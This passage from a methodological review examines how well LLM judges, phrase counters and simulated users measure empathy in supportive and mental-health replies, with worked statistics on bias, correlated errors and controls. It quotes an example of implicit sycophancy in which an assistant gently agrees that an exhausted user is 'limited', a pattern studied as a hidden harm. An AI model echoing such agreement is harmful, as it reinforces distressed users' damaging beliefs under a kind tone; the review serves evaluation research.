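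*Auditing Stealth Sycophancy in Mental-Health Dialogue* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that language models rate their own output more highly (self-preference), but that research concerns other tasks, such as summarising text, and can't show how large the effect is for empathy. Badawi and colleagues left out each judge's scores for its own replies, which protected their comparison from this bias but means their results can't reveal it.

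*CounselBench* gives a small hint in the other direction. Every LLM judge, including GPT-5, ranked Gemini 1.5 Pro's answers above GPT-4's for overall quality, although mental health professionals rated the two almost equally (3.26 and 3.28 out of 5). GPT-5 evidently didn't favour an older OpenAI model, but it might still favour text in its own current style.

### Scores bunched at the top

GPT-4o's empathy scores in the study by Badawi and colleagues averaged 4.78 out of 5, well above the experts' scores. If GPT-4o gave only whole numbers, at least 77% of the replies must have received a 5, because each lower score is at least one point below 5 and the average is less than 0.23 points below it. Most of the replies therefore can't be told apart by those scores alone.

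Subtracting the average difference from every score would correct the mean but leave the tied replies tied. It would also leave the errors on individual replies, and the published figures show how large those are:

mean squared error = bias² + variance of the remaining errors

GPT-4o has a mean squared error of 1.39 and a bias of 0.82. Subtracting the squared bias, 0.67, leaves a variance of 0.72, so its typical error after correcting for bias is the square root of that, about 0.85 points. For the other three judges, the typical error is between 0.88 and 0.90. The experts' averages for the nine chatbots ranged from 3.62 to 4.60, so the typical error on one reply is nearly as large as the gap between the best and worst chatbots.

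Publishing the number of replies at each grade would show the bunching. Researchers could also run a positive control by giving an LLM judge deliberately unempathic replies, like those Lee and colleagues had GPT-4 write to test human raters. If the judge marks those down but gives everything else a 5, it can detect coldness but can't rank ordinary attempts at kindness.

### What moves a model's rating

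*Talk, Listen, Connect* (Roshanaei, Rezapour and Seif El-Nasr, 2025) found high and tightly grouped scores in a different setting. In earlier research, 126 students had described the three best and three worst events of their lives on video. About three online workers read the transcript of each story and rated how much empathy they felt for the storyteller from 1 to 5. GPT-4o answered the same questions. Its average rating was 3.62, compared with 3.23 for the readers, and its ratings varied less. For cognitive empathy, GPT-4o averaged 4.00 and the readers averaged 3.09, with a correlation of only 0.02 between their ratings.

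The researchers then examined which features of a story were associated with higher empathy ratings. The table shows how much the empathy rating changes when a feature increases by one standard deviation. The figures for GPT-4o combine the published effect for people with the published difference between people and the model.

| Feature | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| The story is vivid | 0.09 | 0.16 |
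| The story is emotional | 0.21 | 0.31 |
| The story is dramatic | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| Rater has had similar emotions | 0.12 | −0.01 |
| Details resemble the rater's own experience | 0.08 | −0.05 |
| Rater shares the storyteller's moral values | 0.11 | 0.05 |

Roshanaei and colleagues write in their abstract that people are highly sensitive to vividness and shared experience and that the AI is less influenced by both. Their regression supports this difference only for shared experience. With more vividness, emotion and drama, GPT-4o's ratings rose more than people's.

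The result for shared experience is unsurprising, since GPT-4o had to rate how closely a story about being bullied in seventh grade resembled its own life. When the researchers instead told it how similar a particular reader felt to the storyteller, the correlation between its ratings and readers' ratings increased from 0.25 to 0.35. But its ratings also rose, which widened the gap between its average and the readers' from 0.34 to 0.46 standard deviations.

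Fine-tuning had the opposite effect. After further training on 80 stories, with readers' ratings and traits, GPT-4o's average rating almost exactly matched the readers'. But the correlation between its ratings and theirs was 0.22, slightly lower than before, so it was no better at predicting which stories readers would rate higher.

These ratings describe a reader's feelings for a storyteller, not the empathy in a reply, so they are most relevant to studies that use a model in place of a reader. A model that responds strongly to drama might also overrate replies that dramatise someone's problems, but the experiment didn't test this.

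### Kind replies that make things worse

A reply can sound caring and still reinforce a belief that is hurting the user. In one example from Han and colleagues, a user is so exhausted that they believe they are "just a useless person". The assistant gently suggests that they are perhaps "limited" and would do better to avoid anything that will "prove it over and over". Han and colleagues call this implicit sycophancy, because the reply agrees with the harmful thought without saying so directly.

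To test whether automated evaluators notice, the researchers built a benchmark of 3,000 excerpts from peer support, counselling and crisis conversations, with each reply labelled harmful, neutral or productive. Always answering "harmful" would give a macro-F1 of 0.22. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a general-purpose model, scored 0.59, and four models built for evaluating text scored between 0.26 and 0.60. The researchers' own best system scored 0.94.

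But Han and colleagues also found that shortcuts could produce high scores on their benchmark. A program scored 0.99 using only background information, such as an excerpt's source and the template behind it, and none of the conversation. A simple classifier based on words and word pairs scored over 0.92. Their system's score of 0.94 is therefore poor evidence that it understood the harm.

The researchers built a cleaner benchmark by pairing each of 500 users' messages with three replies, one harmful, one neutral and one productive. All three kinds averaged 62 tokens and three sentences, and they also matched the replies for how supportive they sounded. The task was to separate the harmful replies from the other two, and the test used 306 replies.

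| Method | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| LLM judge with a written rubric | 0.35 |
| Always answering "not harmful" | 0.40 |
| Word and word-pair classifier | 0.50 |
| Classifier using text embeddings (numerical summaries of meaning) | 0.60 |
| Structured scorer | 0.65 |

The LLM judge scored 0.35, worse than a rule that never flags anything. Han and colleagues suspect that it rated harmful replies as safe because they were kindly worded, and it may have. But it could also have scored 0.35 by flagging far too many replies, since always answering "harmful" would score 0.25. The single score isn't enough to distinguish the two explanations.

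Their structured scorer doesn't ask a language model for a verdict. A model first estimates the user's state before and after the reply: how pleasant their mood is, how agitated they are, and how far they show each of ten thinking errors, such as catastrophising. A simple statistical model, trained on labelled examples, then uses the new state and the changes to predict harm. One of its inputs is a severity score:

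severity = 0.45 × max(0, −v) + 0.20 × max(0, a) + 0.35 × d

Here v is mood and a is agitation, both from −1 to 1, and d is the total weight, from 0 to 1, on the most dangerous thinking errors. Suppose the reply about being "limited" soothes the user, so that v rises from −0.6 to −0.4 and a falls from 0.4 to 0.1. Suppose it also convinces them that they really are useless, so that d rises from 0.4 to 0.9. Severity then rises from 0.49 to about 0.52 even though the user is calmer, and a researcher can see that the change in d caused the increase.

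That openness is the scorer's main advantage, because its lead over the embedding classifier is small for a test of 306 replies. The scorer and the classifier were also both trained on the benchmark's labels, while the LLM judge had only a rubric. No real user read any of these replies, so the state after each one is a model's estimate, and the label records what the reply was designed to do.

A direct LLM judge did much better on another set of 36 excerpts, whose format included a cue to the direction of the conversation. It scored 0.74, compared with 0.46 for a version of the structured method adjusted for that format. Language models can evidently recognise harmful direction in some formats. The matched replies are still a useful test because they give a judge that relies on tone no other cue.

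### What mental health professionals noticed

*CounselBench* compares LLM judges with clinicians on a larger scale. Li and colleagues took 100 questions from CounselChat, a public forum where therapists answer. For each question, they collected answers from three models and added the therapist reply with the most votes. One hundred mental health professionals rated the answers, five to each answer, without knowing that models had written any of them. Nine LLM judges then rated the answers using the same criteria.

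| Source of answers | Professionals' empathy rating (1–5) | Professionals' toxicity rating (1–5, lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 4.22 | 1.36 |
| GPT-4 | 3.37 | 1.78 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2.76 | 1.64 |
| Therapists on the forum | 2.72 | 2.56 |

Most of the judges' ratings were higher than the professionals', and the judges often gave the models' answers perfect or nearly perfect marks for factual accuracy. On toxicity, which covered dismissive and stigmatising language as well as harmful content, the judges gave every source the lowest possible score. The professionals' score for Llama's answers was close to that, but they rated the therapists' answers 1.2 points more toxic than Llama's, a difference the judges missed.

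Li and colleagues also asked the judges to copy out any problematic sentences. Most judges found none of the toxic or factually wrong sentences that at least two professionals had flagged. Some found a few cases of medical advice that should have come only from a clinician.

For a harder test, ten of the professionals wrote 120 questions designed to provoke particular faults, such as an apathetic tone, a guess about symptoms or a recommendation of a specific drug. Nine models answered them, and five other professionals marked whether each answer contained the fault. On average across the published rates, about 26% of answers did. The best F1 score of any LLM judge was 0.50, while flagging every answer would score roughly 0.42. The highest accuracy was 0.74, about the same as never flagging an answer. The LLM judges had a definition and an example of each fault, so vague instructions don't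 easily explain the poor results.

Badawi and colleagues also found that their judges agreed only weakly with experts on which chatbots were safer, with agreement scores of 0.26 to 0.69. However, the experts gave all nine chatbots between 4.46 and 4.96 out of 5, which left little difference to detect. Replies with known faults, like those in *CounselBench*, make a better test.

*MHSafeEval* (2026) uses LLM judges to test counselling chatbots over several turns, and warns that the judges may miss subtle clinical failures. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) presents criteria, written with psychologists and psychiatrists, for replies to people with signs of psychosis, and a set of human consensus labels for checking the judges. This check is sensible because a judge's record on empathy is weak evidence of its ability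 to recognise a dangerous reply.

### Other languages and other groups

Most of these results come from English text, and a judge that recognises tact in English may not recognise it in other languages. In *Exploring Safety Alignment Evaluation of LLMs in Chinese Mental Health Dialogues* (2025), experts scored counselling replies using the same rubric GPT-4o used, and also graded the reasons it gave for its scores. Checking the reasons is useful in any language because it can reveal mistakes that the score alone wouldn't. For example, a judge might mark down a reply for not asking open questions when the real problem was that it sounded disrespectful.

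Agreement can also differ between groups who write in the same language. Hasan and colleagues found that Llama's agreement with the essay writers varied widely by race, age and income, and was negative for Hispanic or Latino writers. Researchers should calculate agreement separately for each group, because one overall figure can hide poor agreement within a group. These differences don't establish that Llama was biased, since some writers' own scores may have been wrong.

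### When the model's label was better

Human labels contain errors too, and an LLM can catch some of them. In the study by Hasan and colleagues, one essay said "my heart just breaks" for people caught up in a war, yet its human label was 1 out of 7, the lowest possible empathy score. Llama gave it 6.4. Another essay summarised a mining disaster without expressing any feeling and had a human label of 7, while Llama gave it 1.8.

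Hasan and colleagues picked the 20 essays on which the LLM's label and the writer's differed most. Three assessors, who didn't know which label was which, chose the one that better reflected the empathy expressed in each essay. At least two assessors preferred the LLM's label for 18 essays, and all three did for eight of those.

The assessors co-wrote a paper that argues for using LLM labels, although hiding the source of the labels limited how far that could influence them. A bigger problem is that the essays came from the largest disagreements, where careless answers are most likely to turn up, so the result is weak evidence about the rest of the dataset. The writers had also reported what they felt, while the assessors judged what the essays expressed. Someone can be deeply moved by a mining disaster and still write a flat summary of it, so this difference favoured the LLM.

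A different experiment in the same paper gives better evidence. Hasan and colleagues trained a small model to predict writers' scores, replacing some of the training scores with Llama's, and tested it on unaltered scores. Replacing only the scores that differed from Llama's by more than four points raised the correlation from 0.54 to 0.59, while replacing every score that differed at all lowered it to 0.48. The test set was the same 83 essays, so the exact figures are uncertain. But the pattern suggests that Llama's scores helped correct gross errors and that, for the other essays, writers' own answers were a better guide to what they felt than Llama's scores.

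### Simulated recipients

All the annotators so far read a text and score it. Some researchers instead have a model play the person in distress, talk to the chatbot, and report how the character feels. In *Sentient Agent as a Judge*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) give the model a personality, a detailed account of what has happened, a goal for the conversation and a hidden intention. One character may want only to vent, while another wants help thinking through a moral dilemma.

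After each chatbot reply, the simulator reasons about how the reply would affect the character and updates a numerical emotion score. It then writes the character's next message, taking the new emotion into account. The chatbot's result is the emotion score at the end of the conversation.

Across 100 scenarios, the average scores for 18 models ranged from 19.1 for Qwen2.5-72B to 79.9 for a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, so they didn't cluster at the top. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 31.8. The method also covers whole conversations. A chatbot that offers every character the same soothing words should disappoint those who want advice.

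The evidence that the simulated feelings resemble real ones is much weaker. Zhang and colleagues report a correlation of 0.82 between the emotion scores and the Barrett-Lennard Relationship Inventory, an established questionnaire about how a client experiences a helper. But DeepSeek-V3 filled in the questionnaire instead of a real client, using private thoughts it had written for the character it was playing. The correlation could therefore reflect the model's consistency in portraying a character, whether or not a real person would feel the same way.

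DeepSeek-V3 also graded the conversations for natural flow, attentiveness and depth of connection, and these grades had a correlation of 0.79 with the emotion scores. Because DeepSeek-V3 produced both sets of scores, the correlation is mainly evidence that its scoring is consistent.

Two other checks are more informative. When GPT-4o or one of two versions of Gemini played the characters instead, the rankings of ten chatbots stayed similar, with correlations between 0.84 and 0.94, so the results don't depend on one particular simulator. DeepSeek-V3 also ranked its own December 2024 version 12th out of 18, which doesn't suggest strong self-preference.

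Four people, given the same information as the simulator, also judged whether the character's emotion score should rise or fall at 100 points in the conversations. They agreed with the simulator 85% of the time on average, and with one another 79% of the time. This is a good result, but it tests only the direction of change and not the size. A simulator that added five points where a real person would have added 25 would score just as well. The four people were also imagining how somebody else would feel.

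To validate the simulator directly, researchers could have people with real problems talk to several chatbots and report how they felt after each reply. The simulator would then play each person, and researchers would compare its scores with that person's own. The two might match poorly, since GPT-4o's scores for the chats that Liu and colleagues studied were almost unrelated to users' ratings. A simulator has more information because it is given the character's background and hidden intention, but researchers would first have to learn these from each real user.

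## Using one automated score to check another

DeepSeek-V3's emotion scores for its simulated characters matched its own questionnaire answers, which is weak evidence because one model produced both. Comparing two methods that work differently is a better check. If a language model and a phrase counter both give higher empathy scores to replies about bereavement than to replies about printers, neither the counter's short phrase list nor the model's preference for its own style can alone explain both results, because each affects only one method. Psychologists call this evidence convergent validity. It appeals to researchers who have tens of thousands of replies and can't afford human raters.

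The argument works only if the two methods make different mistakes. Suppose two scorers label replies as empathic or not, and each gets 20% of them wrong. If e is the error rate and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then:

chance that both are wrong = e² + ρe(1 − e)

| Correlation between errors | Both wrong | Chance that a label they agree on is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 6% |
| 0.21 | 7% | 10% |
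| 0.56 | 13% | 15% |
| 1 | 20% | 20% |

When two scorers make independent errors, their agreement lowers the chance of a wrong label from 20% to 6%. The chance falls only to 15% if their errors have a correlation of 0.56, so the second scorer adds little.

### Judges that share their mistakes

The two middle rows use correlations that Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured among LLM judges choosing the better of two responses. Ten judges, made from five small models with two prompts each, had an average error correlation of 0.21. The researchers convert this into a number of independent judges:

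effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For ten judges, this gives the equivalent of about 3.5 independent ones. Three much stronger models from different companies (GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) were right about 92% of the time, but their errors correlated at 0.56, making them equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. Using judges from different companies therefore helped less than one might hope. Pairing a strong model with a small one gave nearly independent errors (a correlation of 0.07), but the small models were wrong much more often.

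*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found a similar result for a panel of nine LLM judges, which was equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one item.

Two automated scorers can make the same errors even when their designs differ. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared LLM judges with Jev, a classifier-like model that returns probabilities and writes no text. On the 84 wrong answers in which Jev was most confident, three LLM judges gave the same answer as Jev 96% of the time. If their errors were independent, the expected figure would be about 50%. Some of the answers counted as wrong may be defensible, because the human raters had disagreed on most of those items.

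None of these experiments scored empathy in supportive replies, so the exact correlations may not carry over. Still, they make it unwise to assume independence without measuring it, which requires some trusted human labels. Without those labels, agreement between automated judges can be misleading. In a small example from *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), two LLM judges correlated at 0.53 with each other, but at only 0.28 and 0.34 with people's ratings.

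### 28,239 Reddit replies, scored twice

In *Expecting Empathy*, Wang and Juan (2026) used agreement between two automated methods instead of a human check. They wanted to know how much empathy people show when someone asks for advice, so that designers could match a chatbot's empathy to the situation. They collected posts from three Reddit forums, on careers, business and personal finance, and the top-ranked reply to each post. A program sorted the posts into three types by their wording.

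| Post type | Wording that defines it | Posts | Average empathy score from Claude (0–3) | Replies that Claude scored 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-focused | A decision, such as "should I" | 19,525 | 0.24 | 77.6% |
| Decision support under stress | A decision and the poster's distress | 3,442 | 0.47 | 61.1% |
| Emotional disclosure | The poster's distress, such as "I feel stuck" | 5,272 | 0.48 | 60.9% |

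Claude Sonnet 4 read each post and scored the reply from 0 (no empathic content) to 3 (empathy sustained over several sentences). A program that searched for phrases such as "I understand" and "that must be" scored the replies on the same scale, and no person scored any of them.

Both methods gave higher scores to replies to stressed decision-makers than to replies to people with a plain question. Neither method's scores differed significantly between stressed decision-makers and people who only disclosed distress. Wang and Juan had predicted this pattern. The two methods gave the same score to 73.7% of replies and came within one point of each other on 97.1%, but their Spearman correlation was only 0.232.

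Those percentages are less reassuring than they look. When the results are weighted by the number of posts of each type, Claude gave a 0 to about 72.5% of all replies and a 1 to about 23.9%. A program that scored every reply 0 would therefore agree with Claude almost as often as phrase matching did.

| | Claude and phrase matching | Claude and a program that always answers 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Same score | 73.7% | 72.5% |
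| Within one point | 97.1% | 96.4% |
| Cohen's kappa (estimated) | 0.11 to 0.15 | 0 |

Wang and Juan do not report kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance, but their tables contain enough to estimate it. Phrase matching gave between 93% and 96% of replies a 0. If nearly all its other scores were 1s, chance agreement lies between 69.1% and 70.5%:

(0.737 − 0.691) / (1 − 0.691) ≈ 0.15

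(0.737 − 0.705) / (1 − 0.705) ≈ 0.11

Kappa could not have been high here, because phrase matching flagged 4% to 7% of replies as empathic and Claude flagged about 27.5%. Even if Claude had flagged every reply that phrase matching flagged, kappa would have reached only 0.20 to 0.34.

Phrase matching did better than chance at finding replies that Claude also judged empathetic. Given the published agreement between the two methods, Claude must have found some empathy in at least three-fifths of the replies that phrase matching flagged, about twice the rate for replies in general. But phrase matching missed roughly three-quarters or more of the replies in which Claude found empathy. Those missed replies account for most of the difference between post types, and no second method confirms Claude's scores for them.

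### Does a bias cancel out?

Wang and Juan expected weak agreement on individual replies, because phrase matching can't detect empathy that a writer implies without using a stock phrase. Their claims are about the order of the post types, and if Claude overrated every reply by the same amount, that would raise the averages without changing the order. They argue that any such bias "affects all types equally" and so could not have caused the differences they found.

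The first half of this is correct, and it is a good reason not to demand perfect absolute scores from a study of group differences. Written out, the argument is:

measured difference = true difference + (bias in group A − bias in group B)

The last term disappears only if the two biases are equal, which high average accuracy doesn't guarantee. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) warns that an annotator with 95% accuracy can still distort a result if its errors are related to the variable under study. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) gives the example of a model that looks for side effects in patients' records. The model must miss them equally often in treated and untreated patients, or the comparison between treatments will be wrong. The distortion can even reverse the direction of a difference, an error that *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) counts separately from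 getting the size wrong.

In the published figures for the Reddit replies, the gap between the two methods roughly doubled when the poster was distressed. Claude found some empathy in 22.4% of replies to task-focused posts, 15 to 18 percentage points more than phrase matching found. For decision support under stress, Claude's figure was 38.9%, 32 to 35 points more than phrase matching.

One innocent explanation is that the phrase list is short and misses most empathy in replies to both types of post. If phrase matching flagged 4% of the replies to task-focused posts and 7% of the replies to stressed decision-makers, it would have caught about 18% of Claude's empathic replies in each group. Claude would then be right, and the difference between post types would be real.

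The other possible explanation is that the posts biased Claude's scores. Wang and Juan's program assigned the types by looking for emotional wording in the posts, and Claude saw the same posts when it scored the replies. If it found sympathy in ordinary advice because the post above it was sad, its errors would follow the post types. The effect wouldn't have to be large. Suppose 22.4% of replies to each kind of post were really empathic. Claude would produce the whole difference it found if it wrongly counted as empathic about one in five of the remaining replies to stressed posters and none of the remaining replies to task-focused posts.

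Phrase matching offers limited protection against this. It also found a significant difference, but of no more than about 3 percentage points, compared with Claude's 16.5. It therefore supports the claim that people express somewhat more empathy to distressed posters, but provides little evidence of how much more.

Hiding the posts from Claude would remove their influence, but it would also remove context Claude may need to score the replies, because whether a reply is empathic can depend on the post. For example, "You'll land on your feet" is small talk in reply to a question about when to negotiate a salary, but in reply to someone who has lost a job of 12 years, it may be kind or dismissive.

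A better test would have Claude score each reply twice, once with the post it answered and once with a task-focused post on the same subject. People could then score the replies whose scores had changed. If they thought the higher scores reflected something the reply did for the distressed poster, the defence would hold.

*Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context* (2021) describes an older experiment with a similar design that used human raters. Researchers took 10,000 online comments that people had rated for toxicity without seeing the preceding comment, and had them rated again with it shown. Most scores stayed the same, and those that changed usually fell. People may react to the surrounding text too, and a human check would need to allow for that.

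### Weaknesses that both methods share

A longer reply is more likely to contain a phrase on the list, or something else a language model will count as empathy. If people write longer replies to someone in distress, both methods could find more empathy in those replies just because they are longer. Wang and Juan's main comparison doesn't control for length.

Wang and Juan also found that replies with more upvotes had slightly lower empathy scores, and phrase matching showed the same pattern. But when a regression held length, post type and forum constant, more upvotes went with slightly *higher* scores. They take this to mean that good replies devote a smaller share of their words to empathy. That may be so, but the agreement between the two methods could not have shown that the direction of the result depended on length.

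Agreement on the order of three groups also can't settle what the scores measure. Claude labelled the form of empathy in each reply as well, and its labels don't match its scores very well. It gave 61.1% of replies to stressed decision-makers a 0, defined as no empathic content, but labelled empathy as absent in only 48.5%. So Claude scored at least 12.6% of these replies as having no empathic content while labelling them as showing some form of empathy.

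The most likely cause is the "behavioral" empathy category, which covers offers of practical help, such as "have you considered" followed by a suggestion. Claude found it in 36.6% of the replies to stressed decision-makers, more than any other form. Under EPITOME's rules, plain advice scores 0. A reader who accepts that rule would conclude that some of this "empathy" is just advice, however closely Claude and the phrase list agree on post types.

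Wang and Juan acknowledge that they did not have people check their scores, and they call such a check an important next step. Until someone does one, the scores are weak grounds for setting a career chatbot's level of empathy, which is one of the uses they suggest.

### Three scorers and a test they had to pass

Jisun also compared automated methods, but first tested whether each could detect a known difference. The study was designed to test whether changing a language model's internal workings could make its replies more empathic.

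A language model represents text internally as lists of numbers. Jisun had three small models process EPITOME's examples and averaged these numbers separately for strongly empathic and unempathic exchanges. The difference between the two averages is called a direction. Steering means adding this direction to the model's internal numbers while it writes, which might push the reply towards empathy. Jisun treated EPITOME's emotional reactions as affective empathy and its interpretations as cognitive empathy, and found a direction for each.

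To test whether steering worked, Jisun scored the replies with two LLM annotators, GPT-4o and a model from Moonshot AI, and with the retrained EPITOME classifier described earlier. The two annotators' scores agreed well for affective empathy, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.70 to 0.84 depending on which model wrote the replies. They agreed less for cognitive empathy, with an alpha between −0.02 and 0.44.

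Jisun's positive control tested whether each scorer could separate unsteered replies to emotional prompts from unsteered replies to factual ones. All three did so easily for affective empathy, with average scores at least 2.6 standard deviations apart. The table gives the separation for cognitive empathy, in standard deviations.

| Model that wrote the replies | GPT-4o | Moonshot's model | EPITOME classifier | Agreement between the two LLM annotators (alpha) |
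|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 2.65 | −0.06 | 0.70 | 0.24 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3.25 | 0.36 | 0.25 | −0.02 |
| Gemma 2 | 2.68 | 1.53 | 0.67 | 0.44 |

The classifier's figures here are rougher than those given earlier, because they use only ten factual prompts instead of 40.

The two LLM annotators used the same seven-point scale with the same descriptions at each end. GPT-4o's scores for understanding differed greatly between Llama's consoling replies and its factual ones, while the scores from Moonshot's model showed no difference. A paper that used only GPT-4o would have reported a clear result for cognitive empathy in all three models.

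GPT-4o may be the better judge. Or it may have given any warm reply high marks for understanding, since the emotional prompts drew warm replies. The positive control can't distinguish between these explanations, because a scorer passes if it responds to any feature that differs between the two sets of replies. Passing is necessary but far from enough to show that a scorer measures understanding.

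The prompt itself is one such feature. A scorer that is given both sides of an exchange could pass by detecting that the user is upset. To test for this, Jisun replaced every prompt with the same placeholder text before running the classifier. For affective empathy, the separations were 3.6, 3.1 and 4.5 standard deviations with the prompts hidden, and 3.5, 3.1 and 4.8 with them visible, so the separation came from the replies.

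Wang and Juan's scores need this kind of check, but Jisun's result can't be used to defend them. EPITOME's classifier makes little use of the other person's message anyway, and Jisun did not run the check on the two LLM annotators, which are the scorers most like Claude.

### Large differences and small ones

Adding the affective direction raised the classifier's affective score for Qwen's replies by 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 2. That is about a quarter of the difference in score between Qwen's ordinary replies to emotional prompts and its ordinary replies to factual ones. The rise was 0.11 for Llama and 0.05 for Gemma.

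In Jisun's comparison, GPT-4o also scored Qwen's replies higher under the strongest steering along the direction than under the strongest steering against it, but the scores from Moonshot's model did not confirm this. The same two annotators had reached an alpha of at least 0.70 for affective empathy. Some of that agreement probably came from the factual prompts in the set, because two annotators don't need fine judgement to agree that an answer about geography is less warm than a reply to someone grieving. Annotators can agree well over a wide range of replies and still disagree about a small improvement.

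The classifier isn't a fully independent check on the rise either, because it was trained on the same EPITOME labels that Jisun used to build the direction. If those labels give emotional wording higher empathy ratings, steering could add such wording and the classifier would score it as empathy. Jisun acknowledges this and claims only to have raised an automated score.

In another experiment, two scorers agreed for different reasons. Jisun removed the cognitive direction from Gemma while it wrote. Compared with removing random directions, this lowered GPT-4o's cognitive score by 0.40 on its seven-point scale and the classifier's by 0.20 on its scale from 0 to 2. Gemma's replies also shrank from about 100 words to 66, so the lower scores may not confirm that Gemma showed less understanding, even though they came from two very different methods.

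After Jisun adjusted for length and for the prompt, GPT-4o's drop shrank to 0.13 and was no longer distinguishable from zero, while the classifier's stayed at 0.19. Because the classifier has a 64-token limit, losing words from the end of a reply should hardly change its score. As intended, using two different methods exposed a problem that their raw agreement had hidden, but only because Jisun looked for a specific weakness in each one.

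### Why a flat line may mean nothing

Adding the cognitive direction changed the wording of the replies a good deal but left every scorer's cognitive ratings flat. Jisun called the effect "unmeasurable" and refused to conclude that this kind of steering can't improve understanding.

The classifier's weaknesses explain this. For interpretations, it never predicted the middle level in 617 test replies, so in effect it scored them only as "none" or "strong". It had also failed to reliably distinguish specific from generic replies in the 16 pairs, and steering would probably have produced differences about as large as those within the pairs.

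How much a flat result should change anyone's mind depends on how likely the test was to detect a real effect:

odds of a real effect after a flat result = odds before × (1 − s) / (1 − f)

Here s is the chance that the test detects a real effect, and f is the chance that it shows an effect when there is none. Suppose f is 5% and the probability of a real effect is 50% before the test. If s is 90%, a result showing no effect lowers that probability to about 10%. If s is 10%, the same result lowers it only to about 49%.

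This reasoning also applies to Wang and Juan's finding that stressed decision-makers and people disclosing distress receive equal empathy. Phrase matching found no significant difference between the two groups, which Wang and Juan count as agreement with Claude. But if phrase matching flags about 7% of replies, then with samples of that size it has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 1.6 percentage points in the share of replies flagged. If it catches only 18% of empathic replies, that corresponds to a difference of almost 9 points in the share that are actually empathic. Phrase matching could easily have missed a meaningful difference, so nearly all the evidence for equality comes from Claude.

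Scores can also be flat because they are near the top of the scale. *The Biased Oracle* (2025) used GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 to judge the empathy of medical explanations written for different kinds of patient. Cognitive empathy scores stayed at about 2.8 to 3.0 for every age group and diagnosis. If the scale ended at 3, as the one for affective empathy did, the judges had almost no room to score one group's explanations higher than another's. In that case, the scores would look much the same whether or not patients of all ages received equally thoughtful explanations.

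Jisun held human judges to the same standard. Six volunteers compared pairs of replies, including eight pairs that Jisun had written to differ in warmth. They picked the warmer reply in 23 of 42 judgements, close to what guessing would produce, and they did no better on understanding. When they compared steered replies with unsteered ones, they preferred the unsteered reply 16 times and the steered one 13 times, and saw no difference 19 times. Jisun didn't count this as evidence that steering makes no difference to readers, because the volunteers had already missed differences that were supposed to be obvious.

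The problem may be the pairs of replies, since one person wrote them and decided which reply in each was warmer. Even the experts in the study by Kumar and colleagues often disagreed about how much understanding a reply showed.

Jisun's rule deliberately requires evidence that the scorer is sensitive enough before a flat result counts, but it accepts a change in scores as evidence of that sensitivity. A researcher who wanted steering to work could therefore dismiss every failure and keep every success. Changes also need to be checked, as the drop in GPT-4o's scores for Gemma showed. Choosing the controls before looking at the results would help too.

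### Better controls

A scorer that will compare two kind replies needs a harder test than telling a consoling reply from an answer about geography. A graded control is harder because it includes small differences as well as large ones. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026) describes one for general answers, using pairs in which one answer met one to five more requirements than the other. All three models tested detected every gap of five requirements, and they detected 61%, 94% and 100% of the gaps of one.

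The same experiment included pairs of equal quality to measure how often a judge wrongly preferred one. For one model, a stricter prompt reduced that rate from about 26% to zero, but also cut detection of the smallest quality gap from 94% to 50%. Much of the apparent improvement came from the model calling more ties. A control that measured only false preferences, or only undetected gaps, would not have revealed this trade-off.

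A researcher could test an empathy scorer by writing several replies of the same length to the message about the father's scan. One would give only the time the results are due, another would add a stock expression of sympathy, and another would recognise why the person keeps refreshing the page. If the score rises only when "I'm so sorry" appears, an unchanged score from that scorer can't show whether understanding has changed.

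Simulation can also test the statistics. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) ran its analyses on artificial data, with and without an effect of known size, before measuring anything on a real model. Three of these simulations led to changes in the study's design. In an empathy study, a similar simulation would show in advance whether 50 prompts are enough to detect a rise of a tenth of a point.

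An automated scorer can also fail because its scores depend too little on the text being scored. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) gave a small LLM judge pairs of medical replies, one written to satisfy a criterion and the other to violate it. The judge reversed its verdict in only 37.7% of 493 pairs. Another language model wrote the replies, so some pairs may not have differed as intended. But in a separate test, a classifier that read only the criteria predicted the judge's verdicts better than chance. Two LLM annotators with the same instructions could therefore agree partly because of the instructions.

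None of these controls replaces human ratings, but fewer ratings are needed than researchers sometimes fear. Chi and colleagues had two people from a counselling programme score 60 replies without knowing the models' scores. The 60 included extra replies with unusual scores, because a random sample would have contained too few. The Reddit data would need the same treatment because Claude gave its top score to about one reply in 400, so a random sample of 100 would probably contain none.

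Human ratings have weaknesses too, and *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) objects that researchers often treat them as the truth when validating LLM judges. People may also score a reply higher because it is long or because they feel sorry for the poster. For the Reddit study, one group of raters could therefore read each reply with its post, while another read only the reply. If Claude's scores rose with the poster's distress much more than either group's did, the difference in scores between post types would come partly from how Claude scores rather than from the replies.

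## What a high empathy score rewards besides empathy

Human raters can reveal the faults of an automated scorer, but their ratings may also reflect something other than empathy. A reply might score well because it is long, follows a familiar script for consoling people, sounds warm or agrees with the user. Each of these traits can also be part of empathy, so researchers can't just subtract its effect. They have to find or write replies that show empathy without the trait, or the reverse.

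### Length

Language models often write longer replies than people do, and Sorin and colleagues warned that readers might mistake length for empathy. *EmPO* (2024) trained a small model on pairs of better and worse replies and compared it with another model, whose replies averaged 152 characters, while human replies averaged 65. The researchers found that the extra length affected both automated scores and readers' ratings, though length correlated with only some of the qualities that readers rated. They therefore added a version of the comparison model that wrote shorter replies.

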